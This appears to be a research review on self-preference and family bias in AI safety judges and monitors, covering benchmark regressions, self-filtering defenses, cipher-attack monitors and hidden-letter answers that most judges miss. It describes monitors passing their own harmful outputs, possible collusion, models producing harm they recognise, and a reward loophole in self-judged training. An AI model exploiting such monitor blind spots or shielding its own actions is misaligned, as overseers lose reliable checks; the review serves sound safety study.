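Naming the model can matter more when it predicts behaviour than when it rates it. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would behave in various harmful ways, and how often an AI agent in general would. In the more abstract version of the question, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. The predictions about a generic agent matched the model's own behaviour at least as well as its predictions about itself did.

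### Commitment, consistency or recognition

Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment and affects how the model then judges that action. People can similarly remember their past choices as better than the options they rejected. But a model might also be keeping its answers consistent with whatever is on its side of the conversation, or responding to text it recognises as its own.

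The bias is strongest when the judge wrote the text and the text also appears in the judge's own turn. With code, judges were mostly less lenient towards another model's patch in their turn than towards their own, so consistency with the conversation isn't the whole explanation. Recognition isn't enough either, because judges rated their own patches and other models' patches about equally in a fresh context.

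Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found the same combination in an experiment that involved no grading. They measured entropy, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is choosing between two equally likely tokens. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. In a closer test of Llama-3.1-70B, one of the five, moving the text into the assistant's turn lowered the model's entropy further. The entropy gap between a model's own text and other text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. The version of Llama without chat training showed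 no clear gap.

Chat models therefore process their own text differently even when nobody asks them who wrote it. They appear to use a separate mechanism to explicitly identify prefilled text, which might help explain why stating who wrote a text has less effect than where the text appears. But Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't measure leniency, and a model can be more certain about the next token without rating more generously.

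Other experiments support the idea that models become committed to an answer once they choose it. In the workshop paper, models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions that had no valid answer, and became highly confident in an option after choosing it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that could see their first answer became more confident in it without any new evidence and were less likely to change it when given contrary advice.

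Telling models that a judgment or argument was their own can also influence them. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), models facing moral dilemmas were far more likely to commit to a position when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment. A follow-up test on four models traced the effect to the word "your". In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read arguments against their answers. They changed their answers more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average, when told that the argument came from their own earlier session. These models seem to have given extra weight to whatever the prompt attributed to them. Commitment to their current answers doesn't easily explain the increase, because the attribution made them more likely to abandon those answers.

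Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code and found no consistent effect on self-attribution bias, though the bias weakened in some cases with longer reasoning. They suspect it weakened because the reasoning is missing when the model later sees its action again, so the conversation no longer matches the one that produced the action.

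Safety researchers worry that a model acting as a monitor might deliberately protect another copy of itself. Khullar and colleagues think this is very unlikely to explain their results, but the monitor's leniency towards itself has a similar consequence, because it lets harmful actions through. A lenient verdict therefore isn't strong evidence of deliberate collusion, and a model that doesn't intend to collude may still be an unreliable monitor of its own work.

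### Longer tasks and newer models

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. Their experiments didn't cover long, multi-turn tasks or agents that summarise earlier parts of a conversation to save space, both of which may occur in real use. The researchers also had few ways to study cases where models take extremely harmful actions without a setup designed to produce them. Their on-policy tests were not fully live, because for the same-turn format they reused actions that the model had written in response to a prompt that didn't mention a rating. This may have made the measured bias smaller than it would be in practice.

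The closest thing to a replication on a newer model concerns ordinary errors rather than harm. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a total of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts, then inserted five errors into each. The same model looked for the errors either in the session that had produced the text or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. The average F1 was 28.6% in fresh sessions and 27.1% in the original session, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

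An earlier version of the study reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, based on the first of three runs. Song later averaged the runs and excluded one same-session run because its records could not be traced to unedited model output. The difference would have been statistically significant with that run included (p = 0.043), so the conclusion depends on excluding it.

The experiment is also a weak test of self-attribution bias. The model had written the texts but not the errors, so the errors were off-policy, where the bias is usually smaller. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzes the data and points out that the fresh session also hid the original request from the reviewer. Without the request, a reviewer may find it harder to notice that something is missing, which could cancel out a benefit from the fresh context.

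Some evidence suggests that newer models are less sensitive to statements about authorship. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, attributing a position to the model's own past judgment had a much weaker effect on the five newer models, and Anthropic found very little favouritism in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But the models in *Self-Attribution Bias* also reacted only slightly to such statements, and they still became much more lenient when the action was in their own turn. To find out whether newer models have the same bias, researchers would need to have them rate their own recent actions in all three formats.

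## Safety benchmarks graded by several judges

Safety benchmarks often use judges from several companies and also test those companies' models. The same answer is then graded by a judge from the company whose model wrote it and by judges from other companies, so researchers can check whether judges are more lenient towards their own company's models. This evidence is observational, because nobody changed an answer's author or wording while keeping everything else the same. If there is a gap, researchers can't tell from the records which of the causes discussed earlier produced it, or whether the other judges were too harsh.

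### Three judges that were also under test

The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* has 500 prompts. Some are written as if by children who are in distress or attached to a chatbot, and others as if by people who want help deceiving or exploiting a child. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and a weighted average of 1.7 or more counts as unacceptable. In one case, a user wants to improve a bot that preserves the memories of "Aria", a chatbot persona. Claude Opus 4.6 explains that no memories are being lost and suggests a therapist, and its answer scores 1. Kimi K2 Thinking begins with a similar explanation but then helps to improve the bot, and its answer scores 2.

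To look for favouritism, the researchers analysed the judges' separate verdicts on answers from five models, 7,489 verdicts in total. They fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of "unacceptable" = constant + β × same family + generator term + judge term

The last two terms account for some models writing worse answers and some judges being stricter. "Same family" is 1 when the judge and the generator come from the same family. Among these five models, the only same-family answers a judge graded were its own, so β measures self-preference.

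Judges were less likely to call their own answers unacceptable (estimated β = −0.350, p = 2 × 10⁻⁹). The paper gives no confidence interval, but the p-value implies a standard error of about 0.058 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.46 to −0.24. Judging its own answer multiplied a judge's odds of calling it unacceptable by about 0.70. If an unrelated judge had a 30% chance of calling an answer unacceptable, an equally strict judge that wrote the answer would have about a 23% chance (21% to 25% across the interval).

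This interval is approximate because the regression treats all verdicts as independent, even though up to three of them concern the same answer. A bigger problem is that the estimate is based on only three pairings of a judge with its own answers, and pairings can differ widely for reasons unrelated to authorship, as in the clinical study described earlier. A permutation test could compare these three pairings with the others, but there are only 60 ways to match three judges with three different generators out of five, so the p-value could never be lower than 1/60, or about 0.017. The tiny published p-value shows that the gap isn't due to the particular answers sampled, but it is weaker evidence that authorship caused the gap.

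The regression also doesn't show whether the judges were wrong, since they may have missed more harm in their own answers or raised fewer false alarms on them. Parents and a clinician labelled 1,021 answers for the benchmark, and adding those labels to the regression would help distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the gap could arise because a model writes and grades answers by the same standard. GPT-5.4's most common failure was to refuse a request and then offer a "safe alternative" that was still useful for the original purpose. If a model's standard for a good refusal allows such answers, it may both write them and approve them as a judge.

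Judges tended to be lenient toward their own answers, but they sometimes graded them harshly. One user asked for a program to estimate people's ages from their profile pictures, supposedly to protect a younger sister, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it. The combined score was 4.7. Claude Opus 4.6's grade counts for 70% of that score, so the total could be that high only if it had given its own answer a 5.

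### Why the ranking stayed the same

The next table applies the estimated effect to the five models' failure rates, using the published rates as a rough substitute for an unrelated judge's verdicts.

| Generator | Unacceptable, unrelated judge | Unacceptable, equally strict judge grading itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 25% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33% | not a judge |
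| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | not a judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 49% |

Self-preference would make the three judges look better, but it wouldn't change the order. Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead of the other four models, and GPT-5.4 is far behind them. In the regression, the gaps on either side of the middle group are 0.92 and 0.81 on the log-odds scale, more than twice the size of the bias.

The order within the middle group is much less certain. After the correction for self-preference, Gemini leads Grok by only 0.03 on the same scale, which is well within the margin of error. A bias of 0.35 could easily change the order of two models that close, but it was unlikely to do so here because Gemini's grades have only 5% of the weight in the combined score.

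The weights matter more for Claude Opus 4.6, whose verdict nearly always decides the result. If it gives an answer a 2, the combined score reaches 1.7 even when both other judges give a 1. If the full estimated bias lowered its own failure rate to 7.0%, the rate without the bias would be about 9.7%. That is still far below the 21.7% of GPT-5.5, the next model in the full ranking of seven, so the bias would not change the ranking. But if a developer required a failure rate below 8%, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass only because of the bias.

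The researchers also plotted each model's failure rate under each judge separately and saw no strong sign of self-preference. They reasoned that a biased judge would give its own family a lower failure rate than other families. But failure rates also depend on the quality of the answers, so this comparison can't isolate bias. In the table, a biased GPT-5.4 would still fail more of its own answers than of any other model's, so it would look unbiased or even self-critical. A biased Claude Opus 4.6 would give itself the lowest failure rate, but an unbiased judge would also give Claude Opus 4.6 the lowest rate.

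Awuni and colleagues corrected for this problem in the comparison described earlier. In their data, the uncorrected measure correlated at 0.95 with the overall strength of each family's answers. The child-safety regression avoids the problem.

### Agreement has no direction

*MHSafeEval*, the counselling benchmark described earlier, used agreement between its two judges to check for self-preference. GPT-4o-mini plays a client who tries to draw out harmful replies and then judges those replies, as does Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite separately. The researchers expected self-preference to produce higher agreement on replies from OpenAI's model, but the judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's replies and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's. Agreement was lowest, at 40.6%, for Llama 3.1, which is unrelated to either judge. The researchers concluded that model family didn't explain the differences.

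In this test, agreement doesn't show which judge was more lenient. The table gives three ways two judges could agree on 60 of 100 replies.

| Both say harmful | Only GPT-4o-mini says harmful | Only Gemini says harmful | Both say safe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 60% |
| 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 60% |

GPT-4o-mini is much more lenient than Gemini in the first row and much stricter in the last. If the first row described GPT-3.5's replies and the last described Gemini's, each judge would strongly favour its own family, yet agreement between the judges would be exactly the same in both rows.

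Self-preference could either raise or lower agreement between the two judges. If they are usually equally strict, leniency towards GPT-3.5 would make GPT-4o-mini disagree with Gemini more often, but if GPT-4o-mini is usually stricter, the same leniency would bring its verdicts closer to Gemini's. Reporting the share of each counsellor's replies that each judge called harmful would be far more informative.

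Even those shares would need careful reading, because GPT-4o-mini's verdicts also shaped the conversations. The search for harmful replies stopped once GPT-4o-mini judged that a conversation had become harmful, so the sample contains many cases it had already marked as harmful. This could make Gemini look lenient by comparison.

Gemini, the second judge, may also have been unreliable. On a sample of 100 dialogues, GPT-4o-mini agreed with two human experts 87% and 80% of the time, excluding cases where the expert was neutral. Both rates are much higher than its agreement with Gemini, although the samples differed. If Gemini's verdicts were noisy, they could have hidden a moderate family bias.

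### Family effects in judgments of quality

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a study of quality, gives a sense of how large family effects can be. It tested 25 configurations of customer-service agents on retail and airline tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scoring the conversations on a 7-point scale. Relative to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents over the others by 0.75 points, an eighth of the scale's range. For a second pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, the difference was 0.67 points.

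Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this excess to the Claude judge inflating the scores of Claude agents. Their rankings suggest that GPT-5.5 may be responsible for some of it. These are five of the 25 configurations:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Rank by tasks completed | Rank by Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
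| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 13 | 13 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the two GPT agents above both Claude agents, even though Claude Opus 4.6 completed as many tasks as GPT-5.5 and more than GPT-5.4. This judge looks generous to the Claude agents mainly because GPT-5.5 ranked them even lower. GPT-5.5 also ranked Qwen3-235B seven places higher than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and this unrelated preference adds to the measured excess. Task completion isn't a perfect reference, since the judges also scored service and compliance with company policy.

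The judges may also differ in how widely they spread their scores, which could contribute. The Claude agents completed 78% of their tasks on average, compared with 51% for the other agents. Suppose one judge scores an agent that completes every task 6 points higher than one that completes none, while another judge scores it only 4 points higher. The first judge would appear to favour the Claude agents by about 0.5 points, even if who made the agents had no effect on its scores. The researchers describe their measure as scale-invariant, but it removes only a constant difference in strictness. Comparing the Claude agents only with equally successful agents would address this.

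As in the child-safety benchmark, the overall order was stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two judges' rankings. But when two agents' completion rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the less successful agent in 31% of cases, compared with under 1% for larger differences. A high correlation across a wide range of agents is therefore weak evidence about comparisons between similarly successful agents, where a small family bonus has the most influence.

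The panel study by Awuni and colleagues gives a cleaner estimate of same-family bias. Four judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers to 194 everyday prompts, making 9,312 judgments. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. It was similar when the researchers controlled for human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons.

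In terms of odds, this effect is close to the one for child safety. Coming from the judge's own family raised the odds of support by 31% to 35%, depending on the controls. In the child-safety regression, the coefficient of −0.350 corresponds to a 42% increase in the odds of an acceptable verdict. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the bias found in judgments of quality also affects judgments of harm.

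Much of the same-family effect in the panel study was associated with familiar wording. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, and controlling for predictability reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%. The judges were also unreliable, since swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but may hide some real favouritism.

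### Sensitivity to apologies and other surface wording

A judge can seem to favour its own answers because it responds to a feature that they happen to share. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges released in 2023 and 2024 for this sensitivity, using answers about misinformation, self-harm and other safety topics. In one test, the researchers added an apology and a refusal to the start of an answer and left the rest unchanged, so a harmful answer remained just as harmful. The judge then compared the two versions and had the option of rating them equally safe.

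net preference = share of pairs where the judge called the apologetic version safer − share where it called the original safer

A second test was closer to normal use. The judge compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its answers began with the apology.

| Judge | Net preference for the apology | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
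| GPT-4 Turbo | +97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83% | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67% | +10 points |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

Most of the judges seem to have treated an apology as a sign of safety, probably because models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests. The effect was smaller when the answers also differed in substance, but a 15-point effect could still reverse the ranking of two models. Judges that agreed more with human labels weren't consistently more resistant, so high agreement doesn't rule out this weakness. Newer judges may be less easily misled.

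A judge's leniency towards apologies could look like self-preference if the judge also apologises often in its own answers. Suppose judge A misses 30% of harmful answers that begin with an apology and 10% of the rest, while judge C misses 10% of both. If A apologises in 80% of its own harmful answers and model B does so in 20%, then A misses 26% of its own and 14% of B's. Judge C misses 10% of each, so subtracting its results still leaves A's miss rate 12 percentage points higher on its own answers, even though authorship has no effect on A's grades. Removing the apologies before grading would show whether they caused the difference.

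The same problem could affect the child-safety results, because many unacceptable answers opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. The researchers set their threshold to catch such answers, but a judge could still give some of them a 1.

### Different standards for different kinds of harm

Some apparent self-preference may come from the choice of independent judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges, including GPT-4o-mini, assessed answers that GPT-4o-mini had written. Most of the questions were requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for help with automated decisions about people. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o-mini gave all of them the same safety verdict, evidently "safe", in six languages.

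Command A, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B gave verdicts almost as uniform as GPT-4o-mini's, although none of them had written the answers. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had been the only independent judge, GPT-4o-mini would have looked extremely lenient towards itself. The judges seem to differ mainly in whether they treat this kind of advice as acceptable at all. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer, the study can't show whether it would have been stricter with another model's advice.

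Judges agree more closely about violence and other obvious harms than about disputed ones. If a benchmark combines the two, an apparent family bias could come almost entirely from the disputed harms. Reporting each category separately would show whether it does.

Giving every judge the same written policy should reduce such differences, but judges don't always follow it. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, mainly on whether users' requests were safe. They distinguish between understanding a text and applying a policy to it. For the second step, they changed the definition of safety and measured how often the verdicts changed:

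steerability = share of texts whose verdict changes when the policy changes

When a safety policy changes, a good judge's steerability should match the share of texts whose correct label changes, so low steerability isn't always a fault. A new policy might, for example, allow sexual content or prohibit even neutral information about a sensitive subject. Alloula and colleagues found that judges generally kept to their own standard of safety when the policy differed from it.

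The judges were better at using new facts. On 194 English prompts containing recent slang or references to recent events, explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. An explanation can therefore help a judge that doesn't understand a text, but a new policy may do little for one that understands it and disagrees about whether it is harmful.

This weakens one objection to the earlier argument about shared standards, that a strict written policy could override a judge's own standard. The child-safety judges, for instance, had instructions to ignore claims that a request was for fiction, research or protection, but a model that accepts such claims when it answers users may still accept them when it grades.

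## Models as filters for their own output, in plain and in encoded text

The idea of having a model screen its own answers predates most of the research on self-preference. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) put a finished answer into a new prompt and asked a language model whether the text was harmful. The checking model could be another copy of the one that wrote the answer. It wasn't shown the user's request or told who had written the text.

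The researchers collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each model then checked both models' answers, so the study includes a small comparison of how models judge their own text and another model's, although it wasn't designed to look for self-preference.

| Filter | Author of the answers | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
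| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 2% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 38% |

Each filter missed one of its own harmful answers and none of the other model's. Both filters read every text, so the other model caught each answer that its author missed. Without self-preference, the author would still be the one that missed the answer in both cases up to a quarter of the time. When the question came before the text instead of after it, each filter missed two answers, again only its own. The probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 16. This is some evidence of self-preference, but it comes from very few texts.

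The difference in false alarms is larger. Llama 2 flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers but only 9% of its own. GPT-3.5 flagged none from either model, so its results can't show whether one set was closer to being harmful than the other.

The harmful answers were also easy to catch. The researchers picked explicitly harmful ones from Llama 2 by hand, and miss rates close to zero leave little room to detect a difference based on which model wrote the answer. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had the same limitation but tested more models. It used 100 harmful requests, each with added text designed to defeat refusal training. Without a filter, these attacks succeeded at least 45% of the time against every generator and 95% against Vicuna, a small open model. With a language model as the filter, the success rate fell to nearly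 zero for every pairing of filter and generator. A model could therefore protect itself about as well as another model could, at least against these attacks.

The filters may have achieved some of that success by detecting the attack text rather than harmful content. When they read only the request, they also rejected 68% to 100% of harmless requests that carried attack text optimised against Vicuna. The study also counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase, whether or not the answer was harmful.

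### Recognising harm and producing it anyway

Self-inspection is most useful if a model can recognise harm that it fails to avoid. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, tested this by giving seven models 500 disguised harmful requests. The models responded to the requests and, as a separate task, judged whether each one was harmful. Qwen2.5-72B recognised all 500 as harmful but resisted only 21% of them. Nearly all the models recognised more of the requests as harmful than they resisted.

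*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found something similar when users requested harmless tasks on harmful material. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 100% to 27.7% when the prompt included an instruction to check the material first. For several other models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate with a check was below 5%. The models could evidently detect harmful material, but they didn't reliably use that ability without the instruction. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may check without being instructed to.

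In both studies the models recognised harm in the user's message, but an output filter has to recognise it in the model's own answer, where self-preference could interfere. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Its method pauses the model every 32 tokens and asks it whether the text so far is harmful. If the model assigns a high probability to "harmful", it can go back and revise. The researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could often tell their own harmful text from their own harmless text. They didn't compare this with the models' judgements of text by others, so the models could still have been somewhat lenient towards themselves.

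Ding and colleagues went further and used the model's own verdicts to train it. During training, the model answered a request, then judged both the request and its answer. Those two verdicts determined the reward:

| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the model's own answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | +1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −1 |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | −0.5 |

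If the model judged an answer safe but inappropriate for the request, the reward changed sign. This discouraged the model from refusing harmless requests or answering them irrelevantly.

Leniency could undermine this scheme, because a harmful answer that the model mistakes for a safe one earns the same reward as a proper refusal. Suppose the model recognises a request as harmful, answers it harmfully anyway, and misses the harm in such answers with probability m. If it considers the missed answers appropriate, the average reward is:

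average reward for a harmful answer = m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1

With a miss rate of 30%, a harmful answer scores −0.4 on average, while a refusal that the model judges correctly scores +1, so training still favours refusal even if the model is fairly lenient. But training can still reinforce a harmful answer, because the algorithm samples eight answers to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are harmful and the model misses one, that one gets the highest score, and the model learns to write more answers like it.

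The training seems to have worked. On disguised requests of the kinds used in training, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 34% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a different set of harmful requests, some with unfamiliar disguises, it fell from 51% to 3% for Qwen and from 28% to 0% for Llama. But the models also refused slightly more harmless questions that sound dangerous, with refusals rising from 2% to 6% for Qwen and from 6% to 10% for Llama.

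A GPT-based judge, independent of both models, decided whether the attacks had succeeded. If the models had mainly learned to write harmful answers that fooled their own checks, this judge should have caught many of them. But the training lasted only three rounds, so it doesn't show whether this loophole would matter over a longer run.

Ding and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's own judgments can make it safer. But their result doesn't require those judgments to be impartial, because a model could be somewhat lenient towards its own answers and still catch enough harmful ones to learn from, especially when it writes as much harmful text as Qwen2.5-7B did before training.

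### When models mislabel their own answers

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) obtained less encouraging results in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*. They tested ten open models and an "abliterated" version of each, altered to refuse less often. Each of the 20 systems responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. ChatGPT-5 labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and several of the unaltered models also labelled the responses, including their own.

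SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 labelled as non-refusals. Qwen3 also reported perfect or nearly perfect refusal where ChatGPT-5 did not. If these models had filtered their own output and passed every answer they labelled a refusal, harmful answers would have reached the user. Some models made the opposite mistake with answers from the altered systems and counted too few refusals, which would cause false alarms in a filter.

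These errors may have little to do with self-preference. A model that calls nearly every answer a refusal is lenient in general, whoever wrote the answer. The prompt also described the text as "another model's response", so it did not encourage the judge to treat the answer as its own. SmolLM2 has only 1.7 billion parameters and may just have been bad at the task.

The prompt told the judges to ignore harm and decide only whether the model had refused. It defined any attempt to fulfil the request, even a partial one, as a non-refusal. Answers that begin with a warning and then give real help were a common source of error. A judge's label for such an answer, right or wrong, does not show whether the judge would recognise the answer as harmful if asked. The study therefore shows that some models misread their own answers, but not that they would miss the harm in them.

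The sample is also small. With 50 harmful requests per system, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for a refusal rate of 50% and about 8 for a rate of 90%. To check the judges, two people labelled all 20 systems' answers to ten of the requests, and they agreed on 195 of the 200 answers. ChatGPT-5's labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with theirs, but the researchers calculated this from the number of refusals per system. Errors in opposite directions within one system would cancel out, so agreement on individual answers could be lower.

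Ding and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Agnihotri and colleagues. The models that recognised harm well were judging requests and had at least 7 billion parameters, while those that mislabelled harm were judging answers, and some were smaller. Neither study tested whether a model misses harm more often in its own answers than in equally harmful answers by another model.

### Monitors for encoded requests

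A model that has learned a code should have an advantage in checking text written in it, and a comparison in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) seems to confirm this. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B that could understand harmful requests in seven codes. They then compared the fine-tuned model as its own monitor with a separate frontier model from Anthropic's Claude family.

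| Harmful requests | Caught by the fine-tuned model | Caught by the separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest code | 87.4% | 45.8% |
| Next hardest code | 88.5% | 80.7% |
| Each of the other five codes | At least 99.7% | 100% |

On the hardest code, the separate model missed 54.2% of harmful requests, more than four times as many as the fine-tuned model. This comparison doesn't measure leniency, so it doesn't show whether models are lenient towards themselves.

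The prompts told both monitors to reject encoded messages. A monitor could therefore mark a request as unsafe as soon as it detected a code, without understanding the request or assessing its harm. That probably explains the nearly perfect scores on five of the codes. Text in the two hardest codes looks like ordinary writing, so a monitor that can't decode it has no obvious reason to reject it.

The monitors were also screening a user's requests, not their own output. Even if they had been reading answers, the fine-tuned model understood the codes better, which could have hidden a good deal of leniency. On the hardest code, the fine-tuned model could have wrongly passed another 40% of the requests out of favouritism and still caught slightly more than the separate model.

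A customer who fine-tunes a model can also choose training data that makes it a worse monitor, for example by teaching it to call harmful requests safe. A high miss rate could then reflect deliberate sabotage rather than the model's own tendencies, and the good results here might not hold against such a customer. The separate model avoids this problem because the customer never trains it.

### Seven judges and hidden letters

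The Chinese benchmark C-SafeQA, described earlier, does include encoded answers. Two of its 21 ways of disguising a question involve messages hidden in the letters of ordinary-looking text. In one, the generator writes such a text, and in the other it finds the message in a text that the user provides. Yang and colleagues report how many of the unsafe answers seven safety judges caught:

| Type of question | Unsafe answers | Share caught, lowest to highest judge |
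|---|---|---|
| Writing hidden-letter text | 746 | 0.7% to 13.8% |
| Finding a hidden message | 976 | 1.3% to 26.4% |
| All disguised questions | 7,040 | 23.1% to 63.5% |

Every judge missed most of the unsafe hidden-letter answers. Hidden-letter questions also led to unsafe answers most often, on average 70% of the time for writing and 91% for finding across the four generators. Together, the two types account for about a quarter of all unsafe answers to disguised questions, so they also lower the overall figures in the last row.

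Stricter thresholds might not help much. PolyGuard, one of the judges, already marked 69% of harmless answers to disguised questions as unsafe, but it caught no more than 26% of the unsafe answers to either kind of hidden-letter question. It seems to have rated these answers as unusually safe.

None of the seven judges had written any of the answers, so self-preference can't explain the misses. The judges probably didn't notice or couldn't read the hidden message. But some may have read it and taken the answer for a harmless word puzzle, as one judge did with the translated sentence about smoking. Yang and colleagues suspect that the judges rely on surface patterns that hidden text lacks, but they didn't test this. Asking the judges to write out the hidden message would have shown which explanation was right.

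The published data would allow a rough check for same-family bias. Each record lists the generator and all seven verdicts, and one judge, Qwen3Guard, comes from the same family as one generator, Qwen3.5. Researchers could test whether Qwen3Guard misses more of Qwen3.5's unsafe answers than the other judges do, after allowing for its general leniency. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison. It would be a weak substitute for a test of self-preference, because Qwen3Guard is a separate safety classifier that didn't write the answers.

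As of late 2026, no published study appears to have measured self-preference on encoded output. The studies of authorship used plain text, and the studies of encoded text didn't test whether a judge treats its own output differently from another model's.

### A test that would separate reading from leniency

A suitable experiment would vary the author and the form of the text independently. Suppose models A and B have both written encoded answers to the same requests, and A is the judge. The experiment could work as follows:

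1. A program decodes every answer, so each text exists in an encoded and a plain form with the same content.
2. Human raters label the decoded text as harmful or harmless without knowing who wrote it.
3. Model A judges each form in a fresh context, under the same written policy and without being told the author.
4. In separate conversations, the researchers test whether A can read the code.

Labelling the decoded text should avoid many of the disputed labels that encoded answers received in C-SafeQA. If raters can't read a text, their labels will reflect the same reading failures that the experiment is meant to measure.

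The policy should tell the judge to decide by what an answer means, rather than to reject all encoded text as the two monitors' prompts did. The sample also needs harmless encoded answers, to measure false alarms.

A judge may fail the reading test because it refuses to write out a harmful message, even if it understands the message. To avoid this, researchers could use harmless texts of similar length and difficulty, or ask questions about a text's content that don't require the judge to repeat it. The test should be separate from the safety verdict, since decoding a message first might make the judge better at recognising harm.

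The judge should also receive the same information about the code for both authors' texts, which is one reason to begin with fresh contexts. If an answer appeared in the judge's own turn, the earlier conversation might reveal the code and help the judge read it, which would lower the miss rate. But *Self-Attribution Bias* describes a tendency to go easier on one's own actions, which would raise the miss rate, so the two effects could cancel out.

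Suppose the experiment produced these miss rates, which are invented:

| Author | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 10% | 35% |
| The judge itself | 14% | 43% |

Three subtractions separate the effects:

reading failure = 35 − 10 = 25 points

self-preference in plain text = 14 − 10 = 4 points

extra self-preference in encoded text = (43 − 35) − (14 − 10) = 4 points

Added to the basic miss rate of 10%, these account for the 43% miss rate on the judge's own encoded text. A study that used only encoded text would show an 8-point gap between the authors, but not that half of it also exists in plain text. If a study used only the judge's own text, the results would show that encoding raised the miss rate by 29 points, but not that 4 of those points depend on who wrote the text.

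Giving the judge the decoded text would help most, lowering its miss rate on its own answers from 43% to 14%. Replacing it with an equally capable judge that had no self-preference, but still had to read the encoded text, would lower the rate only to 35%.

### What could imitate self-preference

The 4-point gap in plain text might arise because A's harmful answers are harder to recognise than B's. B should therefore judge the same texts, so that the difference of differences described earlier can correct for this.

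With both models judging both sets of answers, a regression like the one in *CAREBench* could estimate the effects together:

log odds of a miss = constant + β₁ × own + β₂ × encoded + β₃ × own × encoded + judge term + generator term

"Own" is 1 when the judge wrote the text, and "encoded" is 1 when the text is in code. Both the judge and generator terms should be allowed to differ between plain and encoded text, because A may read the code better than B, and B may make more mistakes when writing it. The eight miss rates are then just enough to estimate the eight unknown quantities. A convincing study would need more than two models, to show how much miss rates vary between judge-generator pairs for reasons other than the judge having written the text.

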